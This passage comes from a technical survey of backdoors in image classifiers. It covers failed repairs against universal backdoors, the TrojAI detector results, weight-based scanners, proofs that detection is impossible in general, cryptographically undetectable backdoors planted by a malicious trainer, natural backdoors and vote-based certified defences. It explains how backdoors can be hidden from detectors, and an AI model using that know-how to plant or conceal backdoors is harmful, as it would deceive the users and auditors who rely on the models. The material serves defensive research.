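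Neural attention distillation uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on trusted images, then trains the other, the student, so that its intermediate layers respond to the same parts of an image as the teacher's. The repair works only if fine-tuning removed at least some of the backdoor from the teacher.

Schneider and colleagues tried all three methods and Neural Cleanse on ResNet-18 models with the patch version of their universal backdoor. They gave the defender 1 per cent of the clean ImageNet-1K training set, about 12,800 images, and stopped any repair that cost more than 2 per cent of clean accuracy. The attack's average success rates, in per cent, were:

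| Poisoned images | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| 8,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |

The largest drop in the success rate was 10 percentage points, and with 5,000 or more poisoned images no method reduced it by more than one point. The fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps of 128 images each, or about 50 passes through the trusted set, so the small reductions were not due to too little training.

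The other three methods may have achieved little beyond what fine-tuning did. Neural Cleanse picks the most suspicious class and trains the model to ignore that class's trigger, but here the other 999 classes had triggers too. Its results are almost the same as those of plain fine-tuning, which suggests that most of its effect came from the extra training. In distillation, the teacher was fine-tuned for only 1,000 steps. If 5,000 steps left most of the backdoor in place, the teacher probably still had it.

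Fine-pruning had little chance of removing the backdoor, because Schneider and colleagues could prune only 0.1 per cent of the last convolutional layer without exceeding the limit on accuracy loss. That layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 filters, so if the figure refers to filters, they removed at most one.

The settings came from earlier work on removing a BadNets backdoor from ImageNet models. Schneider and colleagues tried other settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning and found no significant improvement, but a defence designed for universal backdoors might do better. The universal design may not be what makes these backdoors hard to remove, because the attack with unrelated random patches also kept a success rate of at least 98 per cent after every repair when 8,000 images were poisoned. Large models trained on ImageNet seem to retain backdoors in general, at least when the defender has few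 trusted images and will not give up much accuracy. When Schneider and colleagues allowed fine-tuning to reduce accuracy more, the attack's success rate fell further, roughly in proportion to the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning on more trusted data also helped, but removing the backdoor completely within the same accuracy limit took about 40 per cent of the clean training set, or 512,466 images. At five seconds per image, checking them by hand would take about 700 hours. A defender with that many trusted images could also consider training a new model on them alone. The model in this test was trained with only 2,000 poisoned images, and its backdoor had weakened the most in the other tests, so removing stronger backdoors might take even more trusted data.

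Lin and colleagues repeated fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation on IU with the same amount of clean data and the same accuracy limit, but did not test Neural Cleanse. The three repairs reduced the success rate by 3.6 to 7.8 points. Lin and colleagues write that only a few of the drops exceeded 5 points, but four of the nine did. At the highest poison rate, the drops were 3.6 to 7 points, and success remained between 84 and 88 per cent. The drops for the visible patch at the same poison rate were less than half a point, so the faint triggers seem slightly easier to weaken when the attacker has poisoned many images.

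### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

Researchers who test a detector on their own models can adjust it, even unintentionally, until it works on those models. The TrojAI programme, started in 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, was designed to prevent this. Reese and colleagues report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

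For each round of tests, NIST published one set of models for the research teams to learn from and withheld a second set for testing. The teams packed each detector into a file with all the software it needed and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the test models in a virtual machine with no network connection and published the score. A team therefore could not inspect the test models by hand or adapt its program while it ran. NIST also kept a third set of models, the holdout set, to check whether teams were learning about the test set by submitting many versions.

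Detectors can flag a model's ordinary mistakes as signs of a backdoor. NIST and its partners therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

The table gives the AUCs of three teams' trigger inversion methods in the image classification rounds. These detectors score whole models rather than images.

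| Round | Models in the test set | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best detectors were much better than guessing, but an AUC of about 0.9 still means wrong decisions on some models. The results also provide little evidence about universal backdoors in large classifiers. The published models from the September 2022 round, for example, were classifiers of 10 to 120 types of street sign, and the backdoored ones had one or more patch triggers.

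### Detectors that learn the test

The NIST team checked for overfitting by running detectors from three of the image rounds on models from the other two, and by comparing each detector's results on published and withheld models. Detectors often did worse on models from outside their own round. Some that worked well on the December 2020 models failed on the February 2021 models, although one group's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round.

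In the February 2021 round, several early submissions from the same group scored very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. The group's next version did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, so it had presumably learned something more general. The detectors did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that the teams had not learned to exploit the test set through repeated attempts.

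Small changes in training can also affect detection. In a 2022 round with models that locate objects in images, the successful detectors classified about 94 per cent of models correctly when the models had trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but 75 per cent when they had trained for longer. A detector's AUC on one collection of models may therefore not apply to models from elsewhere.

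### Looking at the weights

Many TrojAI teams examined a model's weights without running it on any images. They computed statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and used them to train a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. Like the method of Berta and colleagues, this approach compares whole models rather than classes, so it could in principle recognise a universal backdoor if some of the training models had one.

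Weight analysis is fast and worked very well on small models, with an AUC of 0.99 for two kinds of malware detector. On the object-detection models of February 2023, it reached only 0.75, compared with 0.93 for Purdue's trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many small weight changes, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Weight analysis is easier when the attacker has fine-tuned a public model, because the defender can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. The defender cannot do this if the attacker trained the model from scratch.

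Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for larger models. But they warn that it assumes a small and consistent trigger, needs a lot of computing power, and can work poorly if several triggers lead to the same class.

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues presented a much faster form of weight analysis called DFBScanner, which looks only at the final layer. For a poisoned image with representation h and target class t, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's weights w_t is

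∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1)h

where p_t is the probability the model gives to the target. Since p_t is less than 1, each training step moves w_t in the direction of h. Many poisoned images with the same label can leave that class with unusually large weights, an unusually large bias or an odd distribution of weights. DFBScanner combines several such signs into a score for each class and compares the scores with those expected of a clean model.

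Yu and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17 per cent of them, wrongly flagged 0.95 per cent of clean models, and took about a millisecond per model. They intend it for model-sharing websites, where backdoors may be rare. If one uploaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about nine in ten alarms would be false, so the website would need a slower second test.

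DFBScanner needs no images, but the defender must be able to read the final layer's weights and know what scores to expect from a clean model. The method also assumes that the backdoor leaves traces in that layer. It was tested on all-to-all attacks, in which every class is a target, so having many targets does not by itself hide a backdoor. But a universal attack may poison only two images per class, which would change each class's weights very little. Its coded triggers also resemble features that the network already uses to recognise the class, so the final layer may hardly need to change. A test on a universal backdoor would be needed to show whether DFBScanner can detect one.

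### Repair in the TrojAI programme

The later rounds of TrojAI also tested repairs. A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the model, so Reese and colleagues combined both in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair reduces a backdoored model's attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and its clean accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model that was clean from the start, the fidelity is just the accuracy ratio, the second factor in that product.

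SRI International tried three methods on the 24 test models of the 2024 image round. One pruned weights. Another used a second network to examine the model's internal activations and reject suspicious images. The third used a similar network to correct the activations so that the model would give the right answer even for a triggered image. The results, with the rates in per cent:

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
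|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for the last method. The other columns imply 0.94 if half of the models were clean and the attacks had originally succeeded almost every time. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other two methods.

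The best method uses a second network to correct the model's activations each time someone uses the model. It leaves the backdoor in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the model without the second network gets the backdoor too. SRI trained the second network on 288 similar street-sign classifiers, half of which had known backdoors, and gave it 300 clean reference images. In a related test, the attack's success rate rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the team used reference images from a different domain.

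Other repairs change the model's weights. In selective amnesia, the defender first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its ordinary task. The defender then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled images. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and the method's developers report better results than with earlier repairs.

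According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can reduce the danger, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

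## Whether backdoors can be detected in general

Every detector described so far finds some backdoors and misses others. Three theoretical arguments suggest that no detector can find them all. The arguments differ in their assumptions about what the attacker may do and what the defender can see, and in how they define a backdoor.

### One dataset with two histories

Many filters try to find poisoned images by looking for outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics. Statisticians in that field assume that most of the data comes from a distribution of a known form, such as a bell curve, and look for points that do not fit. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, object that nobody knows the form of the distribution of natural images. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary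 feature.

As with the watermarked bird photographs, the same files can have an innocent or a malicious history. Suppose a dataset contains 300 pictures of cats in hats, all labelled "cat", and hardly any other hats. A model trained on it may learn that a hat means "cat". The pictures may come from a website where people dress up their pets, or an attacker may have made identical files by pasting the hats on.

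A detector that sees only the dataset gets the same input in both cases. If it raises an alarm with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in the innocent case and 1 − q in the other. Its average error is

½ q + ½ (1 − q) = ½

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Khaddaj and colleagues planted a backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and keeping the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". They also show that ordinary features can have similar effects without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

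The argument proves that a dataset alone cannot always reveal whether someone tampered with it. It does not prove that this is hard in a typical case, because the same dataset can be much more likely under one history than the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack given the dataset S are

P(attack | S) / P(no attack | S) = [P(S | attack) / P(S | no attack)] × [P(attack) / P(no attack)]

For the cats in hats, the first ratio on the right may be close to 1. For the visible universal backdoor of Schneider and colleagues, it is very large, because nobody would expect 2,000 mislabelled pictures to have black-and-white grids in the corner by accident, with the colours of each grid matching the wrong label. This reasoning assumes something about natural images, as Khaddaj and colleagues say every defence must, but the assumption is very safe.

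Other defences depend on assumptions that an attacker can break more easily, such as that the trigger is small or that clean and poisoned images have clearly different representations. The ISPL method assumes that poisoned images do not help a model classify clean ones, which may not be true if the poisoned images are correctly labelled.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

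They call any yes-or-no property of an image a feature, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". Let g(k) be the average margin by which a model favours the given label of an image with the feature, when exactly k other images with the feature were in its training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose p images contain the trigger and each model trains on a random share α of the data, so that it sees about αp of them. The assumption is that for every other feature φ that appears in p images,

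s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for some positive δ. This is plausible for a successful attack. With no poisoned images in training, g is low, and with all p it is high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

To measure these effects, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. For each image z, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from which images were used in training. The weight of image i in this formula estimates how much training on i raises the margin on z. Training on poisoned images greatly raises the margins on other poisoned images, because they share a trigger and a label. The method therefore searches for the group of p images that most raise one another's margins, compared with how much the rest of the dataset raises them.

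If the assumption holds and

δ > 2pC √ε n^(1/4)

the group with the highest total is exactly the set of poisoned images. Here n is the size of the dataset, ε limits the squared error of the linear formulas, and C is a constant. The condition is demanding. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the factor 2p n^(1/4) is about 22,000, so the formulas must be extremely accurate. Finding the best group exactly would also take far too long. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start from random groups and swap images in and out as long as the total improves, and their guarantee does not cover this shortcut.

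The shortcut worked well in tests against eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. Without a defence, the models classified between 11 and 76 per cent of triggered images correctly. After the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the images (20 per cent in one test) and retrained, the figure was between 83 and 85 per cent, about the same as for clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. ISPL did slightly better on six of the attacks but worse on the two simplest clean-label ones. In one of these, its models classified 71 per cent of triggered images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the new method.

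One of the eight attacks violated the assumption because it used more poison. With 2,500 poisoned images, a random half of the dataset still contained about 1,250, enough for the networks to learn the trigger completely. One more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, and the AUC for telling poisoned images from clean ones was only 61 per cent. It rose to 99 per cent when the researchers trained on random 30 per cent subsets instead. The function g had to rise steeply somewhere, but not necessarily at the subset size they tried first. A defender who does not know the number of poisoned images might have to try several subset sizes, training a new set of networks for each.

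A universal backdoor may also break the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature, by using very few images per trigger. If each trigger appears in two images, the defender has to compare it with every other feature that appears in two images. One such feature could be a teapot shown in two nearly identical photographs. Training on one photograph should help greatly with the other, so there would be no reason to expect the trigger to be the strongest feature. The defender could instead treat "contains a grid" as one feature with 2,000 images, which might work if training on some coded grids helps enough with the others. Khaddaj and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, and 100,000 training runs on ImageNet would take a great deal of computation.

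Every dataset has a strongest feature, even if nobody has tampered with it, so the method always finds something to delete. It can make a poisoned dataset safer, but it cannot establish that an attack took place, as the argument about the two histories would suggest.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) replace the informal argument with a theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They ask whether a detector can work without knowing anything about the attacker's strategy. They call such a detector "universal", a use of the word unrelated to universal backdoors.

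In their model, a fair coin decides whether the training data is clean. If it is, all N samples come from a distribution P₀. Otherwise, each sample comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ with probability 1 − γ. The detector guesses whether the data is clean, and its risk is the probability that it guesses wrong. It has error α if its risk is at most α for every permitted pair of distributions P₀ and P_b.

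Pichler and colleagues prove their result for a detector that is given the whole training set and the exact P₀. A realistic detector has much less information, only the trained model and a few clean samples, so if the first detector fails, the realistic one must fail too.

They also make the attacker's distribution very different from the clean one. The total variation distance TV(P₀, P_b) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample. The rules require

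TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β

where β is small. A detector that knew both distributions would find this easy. If all the data were poisoned and β were 0.001, it could decide from a single sample with an error of 0.05 per cent.

The result depends on the size of the alphabet, |X|, which is the number of different samples that could possibly occur. If the alphabet is infinite, no detector that lacks P_b can guarantee a risk below ½. If it is finite, a detector with error α needs at least

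N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √[¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α))]

training samples. For large alphabets this is roughly √(β|X| ln(1/(2α))). Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible samples | Training samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 10^6.35 | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.5 | 10^5 |
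| Handwritten digits, black and white | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256^3,072 | 10^3,697 |
| ImageNet | 256^150,528 | 10^181,252 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so no detector can meet the requirement there.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof resembles the problem of how many people must be in a room before two of them share a birthday. Suppose the clean data has K possible samples, all equally likely. The attacker secretly draws a random list of M = βK samples and poisons the data with samples from this list. The list covers only a small part of the K possible samples, so the poison distribution P_b is far from the clean distribution P₀, as the rules require.

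A detector that does not know the list cannot recognise a poisoned sample, since any of the K samples could be on it. The only clue is repetition, because the attacker draws from a shorter list and will eventually use an entry twice. Until then, the poisoned dataset has exactly the same distribution as a clean one. Pichler and colleagues show that the average risk over all possible lists is at least

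½ exp(−N² / (M − N))

Suppose there are a trillion possible samples and the list has a billion. With 1,000 training samples, the risk is at least 49.95 per cent, so the detector can barely do better than chance. With 50,000, repeated samples become likely and the lower limit on the risk drops to about 4 per cent.

If a detector's average risk over the lists is high, its risk must be that high on at least one list, which proves the theorem. The attacker can draw the list without knowing anything about the detector, so keeping the detector secret would not help.

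### What the theorem leaves open

In the proof, every possible sample is equally likely, so nearly all clean images look like television static. Photographs are a minute fraction of all possible grids of pixels, and detectors exploit regularities in photographs. The figure of 10^181,252 is therefore not an estimate of how many photographs a defender would need. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every clean distribution, but not one that works for photographs.

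The definition of an attack is also broad. P_b must differ from P₀, but it does not have to contain a trigger or make a model misbehave. A secret list of random samples has no common pattern for a model to learn. An attacker who wants a working backdoor has to put some regularity into the poisoned data, which a detector may be able to find.

Pichler and colleagues give one example in which the attack changes the model. The data consists of points in two groups with opposite labels, and the detector tests how the points are distributed along one fixed direction. The attacker knows the direction, flips the labels of some points and moves them so that this distribution stays the same. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, although the classifier's decision boundary had moved. A detector that tested a different direction might well have detected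 the attack, so the example shows only how to defeat a known detector.

They also prove that detection is possible when the alphabet is small enough. The detector counts how often each sample occurs and raises an alarm if the frequencies are too far from P₀. Its error is below α whenever

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

Even for a single greyscale pixel with 256 possible values, a poison rate of 10 per cent, and α and β as in the table, the formula gives about 28 million samples. That many is certain to be enough, though a better detector might need fewer.

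The impossibility result depends on allowing every conceivable distribution, and the same paper shows what a detector can do when the range is narrower. Suppose the defender can rule out enough distributions that a program can learn, from clean samples alone, to recognise datasets that do not belong. With enough clean samples, a detector that sees the training data can then do almost as well as one that knows both distributions exactly.

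Pichler and colleagues state that detection can work in specific settings and often has, but they call detectors meant to work against any attack "an exercise in futility". They recommend that developers state which attacks a detector is designed to catch and assume that attackers will adapt to it. They also criticise the usual tests because almost all of them use only backdoored models and so don't measure false alarms on clean ones.

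### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A detector can also have all the information it needs and still fail because the necessary calculation would take too long. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide backdoors this way. In its scenario, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

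The company's training procedure produces a two-class classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier puts in the other class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An observer is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a black-box observer, who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and a white-box observer, who can read all the weights. They use these terms for the defender's access, whereas the NIST taxonomy uses them for the attacker's knowledge.

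The company uses digital signatures to fool the black-box observer. Someone with a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and adds a small circuit to the classifier that changes the answer if the signature is valid. The signature might be in the lowest-order bits of a picture's pixel values, where nobody would see it.

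An observer without the signing key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, because finding a trigger would amount to forging a signature. Seeing examples of triggered inputs would not help the observer make new ones. This construction works for any classifier, but someone who read the weights might notice the extra circuit.

Against the white-box observer, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of network with one hidden layer:

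h(x) = sign[Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))]

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then learns only the weights wᵢ. The company instead picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign. A total of 0.3 becomes roughly −0.3, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

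The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k, but they look like ordinary random draws to anyone who does not know that direction. Without knowing k, telling them apart from random draws is as hard as solving certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same problems. An observer can have all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the company claims to have used, and still be unable to tell the difference. The proof assumes that these problems are hard, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

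In these theorems, a malicious trainer plants the backdoor. In the white-box construction, the trainer uses clean training data and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who can only alter images cannot choose the victim's random numbers or add a circuit to the network, so the theorems do not cover the attacks of Schneider and colleagues or any other attack by data poisoning alone. Goldwasser and colleagues conjecture that data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable" because of the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues, but two poisoned images per class are probably too few for that filter to find. These papers contain no proof that an attacker who controls only the data can make photographs with a working trigger undetectable, and no proof that this is impossible.

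The white-box proofs are also limited to networks with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed during training. Training a deep network changes all its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in this way would survive. But their result refutes the idea that full access to a model and its data always lets a defender find a backdoor. A user who buys a model from an untrusted company has to rely on something other than inspection, such as proof that the company trained it correctly with genuinely random numbers.

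### Backdoors that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues found a case in real data similar to the cats in hats thought experiment. While using their local outlier detector on Conceptual Captions, they noticed many similar pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798, about 0.03 per cent of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis had used 300 images to plant a backdoor in the same dataset.

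Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes had become a natural backdoor, and used trigger inversion to look for it in two models. When they added the pattern recovered from their own CLIP model to ImageNet test images, the success rate was 92.4 per cent. A pattern from a public OpenCLIP model reached 98.9 per cent. They conclude that a popular model has an unintentional backdoor.

The link to the cakes is less certain for the OpenCLIP model, because its developers trained it on CC12M, a larger set of web images, rather than on Conceptual Captions. The model could have learned the backdoor from similar pictures in CC12M. But a successful trigger is weak evidence of a particular cause, since trigger inversion also succeeds on many ordinary models.

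Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models, most of them image classifiers, and searched them for natural counterparts of 20 known types of attack. They found 315 natural backdoors, which arise in normal training, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1 per cent of the picture, caused the model to assign 93.8 per cent of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted patch they used for comparison was five times as large. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

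Some natural backdoors arise because two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trigger of 25 by 25 pixels that makes a clean model mistake 78 per cent of hummingbirds for juncos, another kind of bird. The pattern looks like a junco's eyes and beak. In the TrojAI models, some classes of artificial traffic sign differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner looking for a trigger between two such classes found the symbol and reported a backdoor in a clean model.

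False alarms were hard to avoid in the August 2020 round, where the planted polygon triggers covered up to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let their scanner search for triggers that large, it flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. They estimate that up to 40 per cent of the clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

The final report on TrojAI gives much lower numbers, but they measure something else. Reese and colleagues count the clean test models that at least half of the teams misjudged, using each team's best detector. In the first four rounds, which all used image classifiers, the counts were 7 of 50, 2 of 72, 11 of 144 and 6 of 144. The 2 of 72 come from the same round as the estimate of up to 40 per cent. A natural backdoor that fools one scanner need not fool most of them, and the best detectors may have learned to ignore many natural backdoors.

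A false alarm does not prove that a model has a natural backdoor. Reese and colleagues treat the clean models that detectors misjudged only as possible cases. These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, or shared a particular training dataset, but neither pattern appeared in every round. Stronger adversarial training might make a model easier to exploit, or it might only confuse the detectors.

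### Whether a backdoor needs an author

The researchers who studied these models for TrojAI prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. Tao and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. For them, a model f has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary images and there is a transformation g, the trigger, such that

- f puts most of the transformed images g(x) in the attacker's class, and
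- a person would still classify g(x) in the same way as x.

The second condition is necessary because a large enough change will always alter a model's answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of covering 80 per cent of a picture with an object from another class, in which case the new answer is hardly a mistake. In practice, Tao and colleagues replace the human judge with a limit on the size of the change, so the number of backdoors they find depends on that limit.

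If the definition of a backdoor leaves out intent, the impossibility arguments mean something different. A model that answers "cat" because of a hat has a backdoor whether an attacker or a pet owner supplied the hats, so a detector can correctly give the same answer in both cases. The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues then shows only that it may be impossible to tell from the data who was responsible. The theorem of Pichler and colleagues also concerns tampering, and the secret list in their proof would not count as a backdoor unless it produced a working trigger.

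The cryptographic argument also holds under the new definition. In the construction with signatures, a trigger exists under either definition, and an observer without the key still cannot find it. In the white-box construction, if honest training would have produced a model with no trigger, deciding whether a trigger exists is as hard as deciding whether the company cheated.

Natural backdoors matter to anyone who relies on a model's answers, because a trigger does the same damage whether or not someone planted it. Planted and natural backdoors differ mainly in who can use them. An attacker who plants a trigger knows it before training starts and may never need to see the finished model. An attacker has to find a natural backdoor before using it, and Tao and colleagues assume access to the model for this search. The need for access gives private models some protection, but anyone can download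 a public model and search it.

Whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally still matters when the defender decides what to do next. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural ones. Natural backdoors may reflect a real resemblance between two classes. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers identify the neurons that distinguish the two classes and those that respond to the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, they call the trigger natural. Adding this test to an existing scanner removed 78 to 100 per cent of its false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30 per cent.

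An attacker could evade this test by making the trigger resemble the target class. Yin and colleagues' correctly labelled universal attack does this with noise that carries the features of each class, and Schneider and colleagues' coded triggers may have a similar effect inside the network. The test might then classify a planted universal backdoor as a thousand natural ones.

That mistake could lead the dataset's owner to respond in the wrong way. If the birthday cakes are an accident, the owner can delete the 798 pictures and keep the rest. If someone put them there on purpose, they may also have planted other triggers that the search did not find, so everything from that source is suspect.

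## Guarantees that do not depend on detection

Since no general method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, some researchers try to limit the damage that undetected poisoning can do. A certified defence comes with a proof that a particular prediction would have been the same even if up to r of the training samples had been changed in any way. The defender does not need to know which samples are poisoned, or whether any are.

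The filters and repairs described so far have no such proof. Researchers tested them against specific attacks, and a new attack may succeed. A proof covers every attack within the limit of r samples, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A prediction can be guaranteed against poisoning and still be wrong. For example, a program that labels every image "teapot" ignores its training data, so poisoning cannot change its answers. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that poisoning up to r training samples cannot change the prediction.

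### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the leading method for defending against arbitrary poisoned samples. The defender assigns every training image to one of k parts by a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the part number. The defender then trains a separate model on each part. To classify a new image, she runs all k models and takes the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

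The rule that assigns each image to a part may depend only on the image itself. If the defender assigned images to parts in rotation, one inserted image would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images within each part and fix the random seed.

With these precautions, an added image changes one part and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. A lead of 2r votes thus withstands r additions, as long as the winner also wins ties. If the winner has n_A votes and a rival has n_B, the number of additions that the prediction withstands is

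r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − e)/2⌋

where e is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The defender calculates this for every rival and takes the smallest result.

### An example with 250 parts

If the defender splits CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, each contains about 200 images, or 20 per class. Suppose 140 of the 250 models classify a picture as a bird, 80 as a deer and 30 as something else, so "bird" leads "deer" by 60 votes. Thirty well-placed additions to the training data could tie the vote at 110 each, and "bird" would still win because it has a lower class number than "deer". With 31 additions, "deer" could win by 111 to 109.

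Removing an image also affects one part. Altering an image counts as a removal and an addition, because its new pixel values may move it to a different part and change two models. The guarantee in the example therefore covers 30 added images but only 15 altered ones.

The defender needs only the possibly poisoned dataset, because the proof works starting from either dataset if the clean and poisoned versions differ by at most r additions and removals. She can count the votes of the models she trained, even for a picture with a trigger, and a large enough lead shows that clean data would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data.

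Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions and removals under which at least half of the test images kept the correct label.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Additions and removals withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
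| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 additions, so a large guarantee requires splitting the training data into many parts. But each model then gets less data, and on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs the models became so much less accurate that the guarantee shrank. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, so the last column has no figure for that case.

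A guarantee against nine additions and removals covers only four altered images, because altering an image counts as one removal and one addition. Feng and colleagues reported planting a backdoor in CIFAR-10 with five. Even for this guarantee, the defender has to accept 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90 per cent.

### Two thousand poisoned images

The smallest universal attack on ImageNet-1K used 2,000 poisoned images. To withstand 2,000 added images, a defender would need at least 4,000 models, even if their vote were unanimous, and each model would have only about 320 training images to cover 1,000 classes. Because the attack alters existing images instead of adding new ones, the defender would need 8,000 models, each trained on about 160 images.

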